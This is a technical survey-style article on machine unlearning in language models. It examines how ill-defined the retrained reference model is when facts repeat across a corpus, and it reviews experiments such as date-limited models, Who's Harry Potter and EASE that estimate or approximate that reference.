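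Given the first half of the opening sentence of the Harry Potter series, the model continued with Hogwarts and Madame Maxime when the sinks were on, and with a city council meeting when they were off. C4 very likely includes pages about Harry Potter, and both the retrained model and the model with its sinks off can learn from them. A larger model with more training might recognize the Dursleys from such pages alone, and it would still be a correct reference for removing the books.

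The sinks didn't reduce the model's general ability. The model with sinks averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size. The main limitation is that developers have to choose the sources before training. The switches can't remove a single fact that many articles share, because that fact is mostly in the backbone.

### Facts that no remaining document states

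Suppose Kerek's page is gone but two related pages remain. One is a publisher's catalog that names the translator of her novel, and the other is an interview in which the translator says he works only from Hungarian. Neither page gives Kerek's language, and a search for documents that mention both Kerek and Hungarian would miss both. A model that combined the two could still infer that her language is Hungarian.

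*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can recover withheld facts from scattered evidence. In one task, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Each distance places the unnamed city somewhere on a circle around a known one, and three such circles are usually enough to fix its location. No training example named the city, but the model could afterwards identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. It did this without examples in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

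Other tasks followed the same principle. After training on the results of individual coin flips, a model could answer whether the coin was biased, and after training on pairs of inputs and outputs, it could describe the function that connects them. The results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complex structures. The training data was also unusually favorable because the team wrote every example to be evidence about the same hidden fact, while real documents about a person are rarely so focused.

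Combining two separate facts, as in the Kerek example, appears to be harder. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models have limited ability to draw new conclusions from facts they learned in training. The team tried to improve this ability by placing related facts next to each other in the training text, training the models on examples of such reasoning, and prompting them to recall the facts step by step.

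Both studies date from June 2024. Leading models have become far more capable since then, so the failures the studies report may no longer apply. Current models also often reason at length before answering, which gives them a chance to recall the catalog and the interview separately and combine them in writing.

A later paper, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), summarizes related findings that models can describe a behavior they learned only from examples, and that they learn more from sources that the rest of their training data shows to be reliable. Removing some documents could therefore change how much a retrained model learns from others. For example, if the forget set contains the evidence that a certain website is trustworthy, the retrained model may learn less from that website's remaining pages.

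### Models trained only on text before a date

A cutoff date is one of the simplest deletion rules. If a corpus contains only text from before 1931, no document in it should mention anything that happened later. Researchers train models on such corpora to study the past, or to test forecasts without the outcome in the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, lists several families of these models, including one with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and another with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024.

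*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a 13-billion-parameter model trained on pre-1931 text. When asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and three New Deal acts with their dates, according to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026). Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so the model could have guessed his name. The acts date from 1933 to 1936, and no model could guess their names and dates from earlier text.

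Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced some of the leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to individual documents. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's libraries. Yet it correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The likely source is *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The library's main date for a serial can be the year of its first volume, so the filter accepted volumes from decades later.

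An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team found the act in a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. They have not found the source of a third leak, the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

To estimate how common such leaks are, Luo and colleagues asked several date-limited models about 1,744 historical events. An answer passed the relaxed test if it added a correct detail that was not in the question. To pass the strict test, it also had to give the right year. Two versions of talkie and one of TypewriterLM compare as follows:

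| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The cutoffs mostly worked. Date-limited models assigned much lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones, while an ordinary modern model showed no such drop.

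The low rates after the cutoff understate how much later text got into the training data, however, because these models forget or never learn most of what they are trained on. TypewriterLM passed the strict test on only 6.2% of the events before 1913, which its corpus should cover fairly well. Its 0.1% after the cutoff is a single event out of 1,168. If it recalled leaked events as often as those before 1913, that one correct answer would suggest about 16 leaked events (1 / 0.062), though this estimate is very rough. A model that fails a question about a deleted fact may therefore still have trained on a document that states it.

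Instruction tuning tripled talkie's relaxed score on events after the cutoff, from 0.3% to 0.9%. Luo and colleagues warn that training with feedback from a modern AI model can introduce modern knowledge, so the leak could come from post-training rather than the corpus. But tuning also raised the relaxed score on earlier events from 8.8% to 53.3%, so it may instead have made the model better at expressing what it had learned in pretraining, including from misdated documents.

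Other date-limited models have passed their leak tests. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested a series of models with different cutoff years. For the periods they had trained on, the models correctly answered 67 of 83 questions about US presidents and 76 of 80 about major events. They named no president or event from after their cutoffs. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, but rare leaks are easy to miss. If a model could answer 0.6% of questions about later events, as TypewriterLM did on the relaxed test, it would still get all of 100 such questions wrong 55% of the time.

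Anyone who retrains a model without a forget set relies on similar filters, and usually with a harder rule to apply than a date. The experiments show several ways in which a retrained model can still give the deleted answer:

| Route | Experiment | What deletion failed to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, templates and patterns | Liu and colleagues deleted exact copies of 50-token sequences | 40% to 48% of the completions |
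| Earlier training data and documents that the search missed | Nadkarni and colleagues replaced recent documents that mention both subject and object | Accuracy 30.7 to 66.5 points above the baseline |
| Surrounding sentences | Oji and colleagues removed Persian sentences that name both subject and object | 14.0 of the 20.6 points gained from Persian text |
| Text in another language | Oji and colleagues removed every Persian sentence that names the subject | 6.4 of the 20.6 points, partly due to English |
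| Related articles | Ghosal and colleagues retrained without the target Wikipedia articles | Shared and inferred facts |
| Scattered hints | *Connecting the Dots* withheld a city's name but gave its distances from other cities | The city's identity |
| Misdated documents | Luo and colleagues excluded text from after 1913 | A few later events, such as the founding of Czechoslovakia |

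## Why the never-trained model is not fixed for facts repeated across a corpus

A retrained model may still give a deleted answer if near-copies, related articles or text in another language remain in its training data. The formal definition takes the forget set S as given, without specifying which of these documents it should include, and each S has its own never-trained model A(D∖S).

People who ask for deletion want a model to forget a fact, a person or a song, and they rarely supply a list of training examples. *GRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for selecting forget sets, notes that users and legal entities can point to an undesired behavior but cannot identify all the training examples that caused it. Someone else has to choose the forget set, and if the content appears in many documents, there is more than one reasonable choice.

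### The argument

1. A never-trained model exists only relative to a forget set.
2. A request to forget a fact, a person or a work describes content. It does not list training examples.
3. If the content appears in many documents, several different forget sets are reasonable readings of the request.
4. Models retrained without these different sets give different answers to questions about the content.
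5. The request alone therefore does not determine what the never-trained model would answer.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third would be false if some rule always picked out one correct forget set, and the fourth if all reasonable sets led to much the same answers.

Bogen and colleagues similarly conclude that the "gold standard" of retraining requires "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs" about what to remove. In their example, a developer could retrain an image model without any of the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman they can find, but photos of people in Spiderman costumes would remain in the training data. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue would take out far too much.

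### Three requests

The table shows what a retrained model would probably answer under three readings of a request. The first column is the question the model should no longer be able to answer from its training data.

| Question | Without the requester's own document | Without every statement of the fact | Without every mention of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which language did Ilona Kerek write in? | Guesses from her name | Guesses from her name | Guesses from her name |
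| How long after liftoff did the space shuttle Challenger break apart? | 73 seconds | Guesses, or works it out from a timeline | Knows little or nothing about this shuttle |
| Where do the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep? | In the cupboard under the stairs | Knows the story but has to guess | Doesn't recognize the character |

Kerek appears on a single page, so all three readings give the same forget set and the argument does not apply. The same is true of TOFU's motivating case, a private person in one Wikipedia article. But one more page would be enough to make the forget sets differ, such as a publisher's catalog that mentions Kerek without stating the fact about her language.

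Suppose a newspaper asks for the removal of its 1986 report on the loss of Challenger. Thousands of other documents give the same figure for the time from launch to breakup, so a model retrained without the report still answers correctly. Removing every statement of the fact would require deciding what counts as one. An article might say that the shuttle was lost "just over a minute" into the flight, or give the times of launch and breakup without subtracting them. Removing every document that names Challenger would also take out histories of the shuttle program, biographies of the crew and many articles about the later loss of Columbia.

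In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on a fantasy novel published after Llama-3-8B's training cutoff. They avoided Harry Potter because it is so widely quoted and discussed that it isn't typical of copyrighted works. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen novel, eleven others and fan fiction based on all twelve, then used NPO to unlearn only the chosen novel. They then scored sentences from that novel's fan fiction for familiarity to the model. The more a sentence differed from the novel in the model's internal representation, the more likely the score was to mark it as not unlearned.

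The team treats this as a fault in the metric, since many people who want a novel forgotten would also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. But a model retrained on everything except the novel would still have trained on the fan fiction and would do well on it. The score may therefore well be right, unless the forget set includes the fan fiction, in which case it is wrong.

Song lyrics are repeated even more widely across training corpora. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched corpora for exact excerpts from songs and books. In one corpus, they found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents. Matching runs of five words covered 94.2% of the song, and runs of 25 words covered 56.4%. The lyrics appear in sources as varied as a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a food review.

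About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appears in seven-word runs in a corpus from before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. If the singer asked for the song's removal, deleting text that matches its lyrics would also delete the poem, even though the poem isn't derived from the song.

### A thousand copies

A disagreement over a few documents out of a thousand sounds harmless, so the fourth premise needs more support. Suppose that each copy of a fact independently teaches it to the model with a probability of 0.02, and that the model can answer if at least one copy succeeds. With n copies, the probability of recall is

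1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Copies in the corpus | Probability of recall | Loss from deleting one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 | 0.00000000003 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 copies, each one has a counterfactual influence of practically zero. The thousand individual influences add up to about 0.00000003, yet deleting all the copies lowers recall from 1 to 0. Suppose a thousand websites each ask a developer to remove their page. If the developer judges each request against a model retrained without that page alone, the right response is to leave the model unchanged every time, whereas a single joint request from all the websites would require removing the fact.

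Differential privacy guarantees weaken similarly as deletions accumulate. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model trained with differential privacy already meets the formal definition of unlearning for any one example, so the developer need not do anything to delete it. For k deletions, the standard bound grows from ε to kε. With ε at 0.1, the bound for a thousand deletions allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰, which is too loose to be useful.

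The toy model also shows that the classification of borderline documents can determine whether the never-trained model recalls a fact. Deleting the first 900 copies lowers recall only to 0.87, but deleting another 90 lowers it to 0.18. Two careful teams could agree on 900 documents and disagree about whether the last 100 state the fact or merely allude to it. If those 100 do teach the fact, a team that keeps them in the corpus gets a never-trained model that recalls it 87% of the time, while a team that removes them gets one that never recalls it.

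### How recall grows with frequency in real models

Recall rises more slowly in practice than in the toy model. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng et al., 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence for "Where was Dante born?" BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. In the toy model, the same increase in documents would raise recall from 18% to 100%.

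This is probably partly because some facts are much easier to learn than others, so an average over many facts rises more gradually than the curve for any one of them. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in general, since people who could see the relevant background text did best on them.

Even when accuracy rises more slowly with the number of documents, a single deletion is no more noticeable at high frequencies. In the BLOOM figures, accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. If deletion followed the same curve in reverse, removing one document out of 10,000 would lower accuracy by about 0.0004 points, and removing nine out of every ten would lower it by about 10.

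Kandpal and colleagues also tested deletion directly. They sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, removed every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any sampled question, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy hardly changed for questions that originally had few such documents, because the model trained on the full corpus had also done badly on them. It fell most for questions that originally had many, although deleting just one document should matter least for those questions.

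This removed about 30% of the corpus, much of it unnecessarily. The team read a sample of 300 matched documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained some relevant information. The retrained model also had 30% fewer training steps, which probably lowered its accuracy slightly.

Copies also differ in how much a model learns from them. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after marking which people, places and things each passage mentions. Accuracy reached 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, compared with 7.4% on the whole test, which consists mostly of rare facts. But the largest model learned some facts from ten passages or fewer and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. For the most frequent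 facts, correct answers were more common when a larger share of the passages named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or description. If that link is causal, a forget set of 100 passages that name both could remove more knowledge than a forget set of 100 that refer to them indirectly.

### Deleting only the requester's documents

One way to fix the reference is to delete only what the requester wrote, published or owns. The forget set is then a definite list, and deleting it is sometimes all the requester needs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who objects that a company used their data without consent. That person may not care whether the model can still infer things about them from data the company was allowed to use.

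The list of documents to remove is less definite when people appear in documents that belong to others. Bogen and colleagues ask which photos an image model's developer should delete when a person requests it. The developer could delete only photos that show that person alone, or also family photos and pictures with the person in the background.

The main weakness of using a never-trained model as the reference is that it can still produce the content meant to be removed, which could mislead a court. In US copyright law, a defendant can argue that it created a similar work independently. An AI company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work, show that the new model still produces something similar, and conclude that the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because other copies of the work, or works derived from it, may remain in the training data.

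In the toy model, the company could make this argument about any one of the thousand copies, even if all of them derive from the plaintiff's original. Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs and would still occur if any one of them were removed.

Bogen and colleagues also describe CommonCanvas, a real image generator that resembles this kind of reference. It was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. These included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but some were personal photographs in which he appears, for instance from Disney World. The model can still produce images that a court might find substantially similar to him.

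### Deleting every instance

Triantafillou and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for a larger task than "untraining". Let S_full be all the examples in the corpus that express some concept or behavior, and let S be a representative selection of them. The target is A(D∖S) for untraining and A(D∖S_full) for unlearning. In their example with simple shapes, unlearning the concept "circle or star" makes the model fail on every circle and star, including those outside S. The two targets are the same if S contains every instance, as it does for Kerek's page.

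This distinction explains many disagreements about whether a method has worked, but it does not determine the reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that developers may be unable to specify S_full in practice, and that a partial S does not determine the concept. For example, Kerek's page is an instance of "Ilona Kerek", of "novelists who wrote in Hungarian" and of "novelists", and each concept has a different S_full. The definition also excludes general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from so many kinds of examples that no subset is the natural one to remove.

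Even a precise concept leaves the choice of documents open. Wikipedia passages refer to Buffalo, New York, as "the Queen City", "this city" or "his hometown", and "Buffalo" can also mean a football team or an animal. Gottesman and colleagues compared several ways of finding every passage about a given person, place or thing:

| Search method | Share of retrieved passages that are correct, in large searches |
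|---|---|
| Full name, exact capitals | 84% |
| Full name and nicknames, any capitals | 27% |
| Links, context and indirect references | at least 97% |

For 66% to 80% of the 1,000 names tested, the third method also found more correct passages than the simpler searches. If a developer promised to delete "every mention of Buffalo", each method would produce a different forget set and so a different never-trained model.

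Some information has no instances in the training data to delete. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears there, from latent information, which a model can derive from it. In their example, if one text says Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another says Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model trained on both could conclude that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Their third category, higher-order concepts, covers complex combinations of the other two, such as "Spiderman" or "justice".

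Suppose Carlos wants the model to forget which city he will be in. No document states it, so S_full, taken literally, is empty and the never-trained model is simply the original model. Deleting either the text about the party or Susan's address would block the inference. The first deletion gives a retrained model that still has information about where Susan lives, while the second gives one that still has information about the party. Choosing to delete the text about Carlos because he made the request would be a judgment about whose data matters, and the definition contains no rule for making it.

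*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) chooses these supporting facts by computing a minimum cut, the smallest set of links in a network whose removal separates one point from another. In a test on Qwen3.5-27B, the minimum-cut forget set and an ordinary one each had 236 examples. The minimum cut improved the forgetting score for all five unlearning methods, by 0.033 to 0.167, but it also did more damage to related knowledge with every method. With plain gradient ascent, the score for that knowledge fell from 0.857 to 0.745. There can also be more than one minimum cut. Carlos's case has two, each a single document.

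*From Domains to Instances* (2026) describes an "ideal" forget set that adds paraphrases and logical consequences of the targeted text, including some that may not occur in the training data. Such a set can help train a model to avoid an answer however it is worded. It is less useful for defining a never-trained model, because removing sentences that were never in the corpus doesn't change the corpus.

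### Imagining a world without the fact

Another proposal is to ask what a model would answer if the fact had never been true. This would require more than deleting documents. If Challenger had landed safely, journalists would have written about the landing instead of the accident. Later missions, budgets and safety rules would have been different, and so would everything written about them. A developer would have to invent that world's documents, because they are not a subset of the real corpus. There are also many such worlds, since the launch might have gone well, been postponed, or ended in a different accident.

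If every document about the Challenger disaster were deleted from the real corpus, the remaining text would still show a gap in shuttle flights from early 1986 to 1988 and the construction of a new shuttle, Endeavour, to replace one that is never named. A capable model might infer an accident from this. A corpus that ends before 1986 would have none of these traces, but it would also lack everything else that has happened since.

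For Kerek, the imagined world and the deletion give nearly the same result, because nobody wrote anything in response to her page. The difference grows with how much a fact has influenced what other people wrote.

### Choosing a forget set in practice

Developers still have to choose some forget set, and several papers from 2026 measure how much the choice matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, worked with 20 of TOFU's authors. For each author, they trained the model on ten facts and requested the removal of only five. In a second version, the request also included five facts that the model had never been trained on. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent:

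| Facts | Before | Five trained facts requested | Five never-trained facts also requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Trained but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first version, the model's knowledge of the omitted facts declined about as much as its knowledge of unrelated authors, so forgetting half of what it knew about a person did not spread to the other half. The team counts this as a privacy failure, but it is one only if the request was to forget the person. By the formal definition, the omitted facts should remain, since a model retrained without the five requested facts would still have trained on the other five.

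The second version is a failure on either reading. The extra facts were never in the training data, so including them in the forget set does not change the never-trained model. But with them included, gradient ascent did much more damage to what the model knew about other authors.

The team's own method builds the forget set by asking the model what it knows about a person and keeping the answers it gives consistently. This works without access to the training data and targets what users would see. But as the team acknowledges, it does not establish which document taught the model a fact, and consistent wrong answers stay in the set. A confident guess from a name could get in the same way. Because this forget set consists of model outputs, a developer cannot remove it from the corpus and retrain. The team's experiments therefore use the result of applying the same unlearning method to the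 original TOFU data as the "gold standard", rather than a retrained model.

Jha and colleagues tested the whole process, from request to unlearned model. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, has 4,616 hit songs and 50 books, and each request names 50 works that a model should stop reproducing. They count a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. They built forget sets with three search methods and unlearned them with SimNPO. This reduced the number of extractable passages by an average of about 21% in the requested works, and by 23% to 26% in works that nobody had asked to remove.

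Jha and colleagues then built forget sets directly from the passages used in the test, so that no search could miss any of them. Extractable passages fell by 99.4% in the requested works but also by 86.3% in the others. They suspect that the works share supporting text in the corpus. The unlearning methods may also weaken verbatim recall whatever the forget set contains.

The effect of the same forget set also varies widely by method. With one set of search results, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the extractable passages in the requested works, RMU removed 32.8% and UNDIAL removed 98.2%, averaged over three models. Because the forget set was the same, so was the never-trained model that serves as the reference. CleanSlate does not include that model, so we can't tell from these figures which method came closest to it. The never-trained model might still complete many of the passages, as retrained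 models do with lingering sequences.

*GRACE* starts from a few examples of an unwanted behavior and selects a compact forget set whose combined effect on the model's parameters points in the same direction as that of the examples. A small set saves computation but defines the target poorly. If a corpus contains 1,000 copies of a fact, a method might suppress the answer by training on only ten of them. A model retrained without those ten would still recall the fact almost every time, so by the formal definition the method has removed far too much, even though it did what the requester wanted.

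## Estimating the never-trained model's answers without retraining

Even when everyone agrees on the forget set, few developers can afford to pretrain a second model without that data to see how it answers. The NULL architecture avoids the need for a second model by letting developers switch off sources, but they must choose those sources before training. For other models, researchers have to estimate the never-trained model's answers. Only some of these estimates have been compared with real retraining.

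### Generic predictions for Harry Potter text

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt at this when they tried to remove the Harry Potter books from the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Their procedure took about one GPU-hour, while pretraining the model had taken over 184,000. For each token in the books, they estimated what a model that had not trained on the books would predict next, which they called the generic prediction.

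One example is the unfinished sentence "Harry Potter studies". The original model's most likely next word is "magic", with a probability of 22%. A model never trained on text about Harry Potter might continue with "art" or "at the local elementary school".

They combined two ways of finding such continuations. In one, they trained the original model further on the books, which gave a "reinforced" model. If a token's score rises during this extra training, the token probably has something to do with the books, so the formula lowers it:

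v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original)

where v stands for the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and α is 5. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the extra training raises the score of "magic" from 4 to 5 and leaves "the" at 3. The generic score of "magic" is then 4 − 5 × 1 = −1, and "the" becomes the more likely word. The formula fails if the original model is already almost certain. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", it gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione", and more training on the books can hardly raise that.

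The other method replaced distinctive words with ordinary ones. GPT-4 supplied substitutes for about 1,500 expressions, such as "Jon" for Harry and "Skyball" for Quidditch. Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the altered text, used those scores in place of v_original, and fine-tuned the model to make the resulting predictions on the unaltered text. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" dropped to zero, and that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model answered that he is a British actor, writer and director.

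A model with no information beyond the name might well give a similar answer, but the evaluation did not include a retrained model. Eldan and Russinovich scored the model's familiarity with the books on 300 prompts, not counting apparent lucky guesses. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after unlearning. They regarded the remaining familiarity as leaks, such as the unlearned model including Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. But a model retrained without the seven books would have been trained on many web pages that mention Hogwarts, so it would probably list the school too.

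The forget set is also unclear. The team's unlearning data contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The team acknowledges that the method may also remove what the model learned from Wikipedia's article on the books, and suggests teaching the model that material again.

They also tested the method on Phi-1.5, a small model trained only on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. The original Phi-1.5, which had not seen the books, would have made a convenient never-trained reference, but the paper presents only the Llama results.

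In a later comparison on the MUSE benchmark, the method came close to a retain model's verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books but left most of the original model's knowledge of them in place. Other researchers did not have the original code, so differences in implementation may explain part of this result.

### Borrowing the answers given for other names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, developed the name replacement into a method for forgetting a person. One of their examples is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, born in 1819 in Rantzau. The aim is to remove what the model knows about him while keeping other facts from his Wikipedia page, such as that Rantzau is in Holstein. The original model serves as a "teacher", whose predictions the unlearned model learns to imitate:

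1. Replace Wattenbach's name in the text with another name, such as Paul Marston.
2. Have the original model predict the next word, with an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston.
3. Move any probability that falls on Marston's name back to Wattenbach's, so that the text does not change its subject.

The team repeated this with 20 little-known names and averaged the predictions:

p_teacher(y | x) = (1/20) · Σᵢ p(y | x, with the name replaced by name i)

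They justify the average by imagining that Wattenbach was a different person, with a life drawn at random from everyone's. Each replacement name stands for one such life.

This discards the hints in the original name. The 20 replacements include Najaf Mansoor, Ann Drummond and Elsa Nordström, and none looks Hungarian. If the team applied the method to Ilona Kerek, the teacher would rarely answer "Hungarian", whereas the never-trained model in the running example does so 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues were more careful with book titles, replacing *Shale Stories* with titles like *Slate Tales*, because a model that has never encountered the book can still guess that it is about rock. Replacing Kerek's name with other Hungarian names would also preserve the hint that she is Hungarian.

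Averaging also makes the model abstain more often. Suppose that for each of the 20 names, the original model gives 70% probability to a different profession and 30% to "I don't know". After averaging, each profession has only 3.5%, so "I don't know", still at 30%, becomes the most likely answer. The experiments showed a similar effect. When asked about the professions of Benedetto Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, a model trained with a single replacement name answered that he was a Swiss-Italian physician, naturalist and philosopher. The model trained with 20 names answered that it couldn't find any information about him.

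Liu and colleagues count such replies as a success, since one of their criteria is that the model should not invent facts. They had no retrained model for the 100 real people in this test, because Llama 2 had learned about them in pretraining. On TOFU, where a retain model is available, they found that the single-name variant matched it better. On the 10% forget set, both variants passed the forget quality test, which most other methods failed, but the single-name variant scored higher.

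The truth ratios explain why. With 20 names, many ratios were close to 1, meaning that the model assigned the right answer about the same probability as the wrong ones. The retain model and the single-name variant had more extreme ratios, probably because each tends to settle on one invented answer.

The average over 20 names might still resemble the average over many retrained models, each confident in a different answer. Testing this would require many retain models. For the TOFU result, the team evaluated each method after every pass through the training data and reported the pass with the best forget quality. A developer without a retain model could not choose the stopping point this way.

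### Unseen text of the same kind

A simpler approach leaves the forget set alone and tests the original model on similar texts that it never trained on. If S is the forget set and U is a set of comparable unseen texts, the estimate is

average score of A(D∖S) on S ≈ average score of A(D) on U

This works only if the texts in S and U are equally easy for a model that has seen neither, and if training on S does not change how well the model does on U.

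Random selection satisfies the first condition. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from zero to 256, so the texts they never inserted are a fair comparison group. They criticize an earlier test that compared Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training cutoff, because references to dates and recent events identified the newer articles whether or not the model had memorized the older ones.

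Hubble can also test the second condition, because each model with insertions has a matching model trained without them. If the insertions had no effect on unseen texts, both models should do equally well on such texts. They did for most of the inserted test sets. The model with insertions was slightly better on unseen questions from PopQA, a trivia test, and worse on unseen questions from WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. An estimate based on unseen text would therefore be slightly too high for PopQA and too low for WinoGrande.

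The same comparison group shows how many copies it takes before there is much to remove. Wei and colleagues used the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, to distinguish inserted biographies from unseen ones:

| Copies of each inserted biography | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance. By this measure, the original model responds almost the same way to a biography that appeared once in its training data as to one that never appeared, so it is already close to its never-trained reference.

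The main limitation is that the estimate is only an average. Unseen pages about 100 other novelists could show how often the model guesses a novelist's language correctly, but not what it would answer about Kerek. For a famous subject, such as a popular series of wizard novels, there may be no comparable unseen text, because no one has kept an equally popular series out of the training data.

### What paired pretraining adds

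The standard Hubble model, trained without insertions, can also serve as a direct reference for individual questions. But it lacks all the inserted books, biographies and test questions, while a realistic forget set might contain only the biographies. To test whether the different kinds of text affect each other, Wei and colleagues trained three 1-billion-parameter models, each with insertions for only one kind of risk: copyright, privacy or contaminated tests. Each behaved like the model trained with all the insertions when tested on its own kind of text. The standard model is therefore a reasonable reference for removing one kind of insertion.

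It also shows where an unlearning method goes wrong. The three methods the team tested moved the model toward the standard model on the texts to be removed, but also on the texts it was supposed to keep. Testing only on the forget set would not have revealed the change on the texts to be kept.

The timing of insertions also matters. In one 1-billion-parameter model, all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, and the model had not memorized them by the end, so the original model is a good estimate of the never-trained one for those texts.

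### Correcting the original model's predictions

Cong and colleagues reason that unlearning should start from the original model's probabilities and undo only the change that the forget set caused. For a question q and a possible answer y, they define that change as

Δ(y, q) = log p(y | q, D) − log p(y | q, D∖S)

Subtracting Δ from the original model's log-probability gives the never-trained model's log-probability, by definition. In the Kerek example, the original model answers "Hungarian" 95% of the time and the never-trained model 60%, so Δ is log(0.95/0.60), or about 0.46. Suppose their probabilities for "German" are 2% and 15%. Then Δ for that answer is about −2.0, so subtracting Δ has to make some wrong answers more likely as well as make the right one less likely.

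This explains why a fixed limit on the right answer's probability can be too strict. Cong and colleagues prove that if the never-trained model gives a set of answers a total probability of ρ, and unlearning lowers that total to α or less, the two models' distributions differ by at least ρ − α in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers. If the never-trained model gives "Hungarian" a probability of 0.60 and the limit is 5%, the distance is at least 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, whatever the unlearning method.

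The definition of Δ is circular in practice, because calculating it requires the never-trained model. The team's method, EASE, estimates it with two small assistant models, made from the first layers of the original model. They first search the retain set for the examples most similar to the forget set. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and these neighbors, while the compensation assistant learns only the neighbors. EASE then combines the logits:

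ℓ_EASE = ℓ_original − β⁻ · ℓ_deletion + β⁺ · ℓ_compensation

If the forget set is Kerek's page, the neighbors, which stand in for the missing reference, might be pages about other Hungarian novelists. Both assistants learn that such novelists usually write in Hungarian. If the weights β⁻ and β⁺ are equal, this shared knowledge roughly cancels out, and EASE subtracts mainly what is specific to Kerek.

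Cong and colleagues prove that small errors in the estimated Δ cause only small errors in the probabilities. If the estimate is off by at most η for every answer, apart from a constant that cancels out, each probability is within a factor of e^(2η) of its correct value. For η = 0.1, that factor is about 1.22. However, η can't be measured without the never-trained model, so the proof does not show that EASE is accurate on any particular question.

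They therefore tested it against retain models. On TOFU's 5% forget set with Llama-2-7B, they compared the distributions of truth ratios using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from the retain model was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD (which subtracts the logits of a single assistant) and 0.268 for SimNPO. The intervals for EASE and ULD overlap, so their order is uncertain. On forget quality, SimNPO instead scores higher than EASE, at 0.99 versus 0.92, although both pass easily.

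The result depends heavily on which neighbors the assistants are trained on. When the team chose 40 retain examples at random instead of by similarity, forget quality fell from 0.92 to 0.27, and the ROUGE score on the retain set fell from 79 to 4. The retain score also fell to 4 when they picked the 40 most similar examples from a pool of 500 instead of 200, even though the larger pool supplied closer neighbors, which should have improved the estimate.

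On MUSE, EASE was less accurate. The last row of this table comes from a separate test in which both weights were 0.8 for every dataset:

| Model | News, verbatim | News, knowledge | Books, verbatim | Books, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 99.7 | 47.1 |
| Retain | 20.2 | 31.7 | 14.5 | 30.3 |
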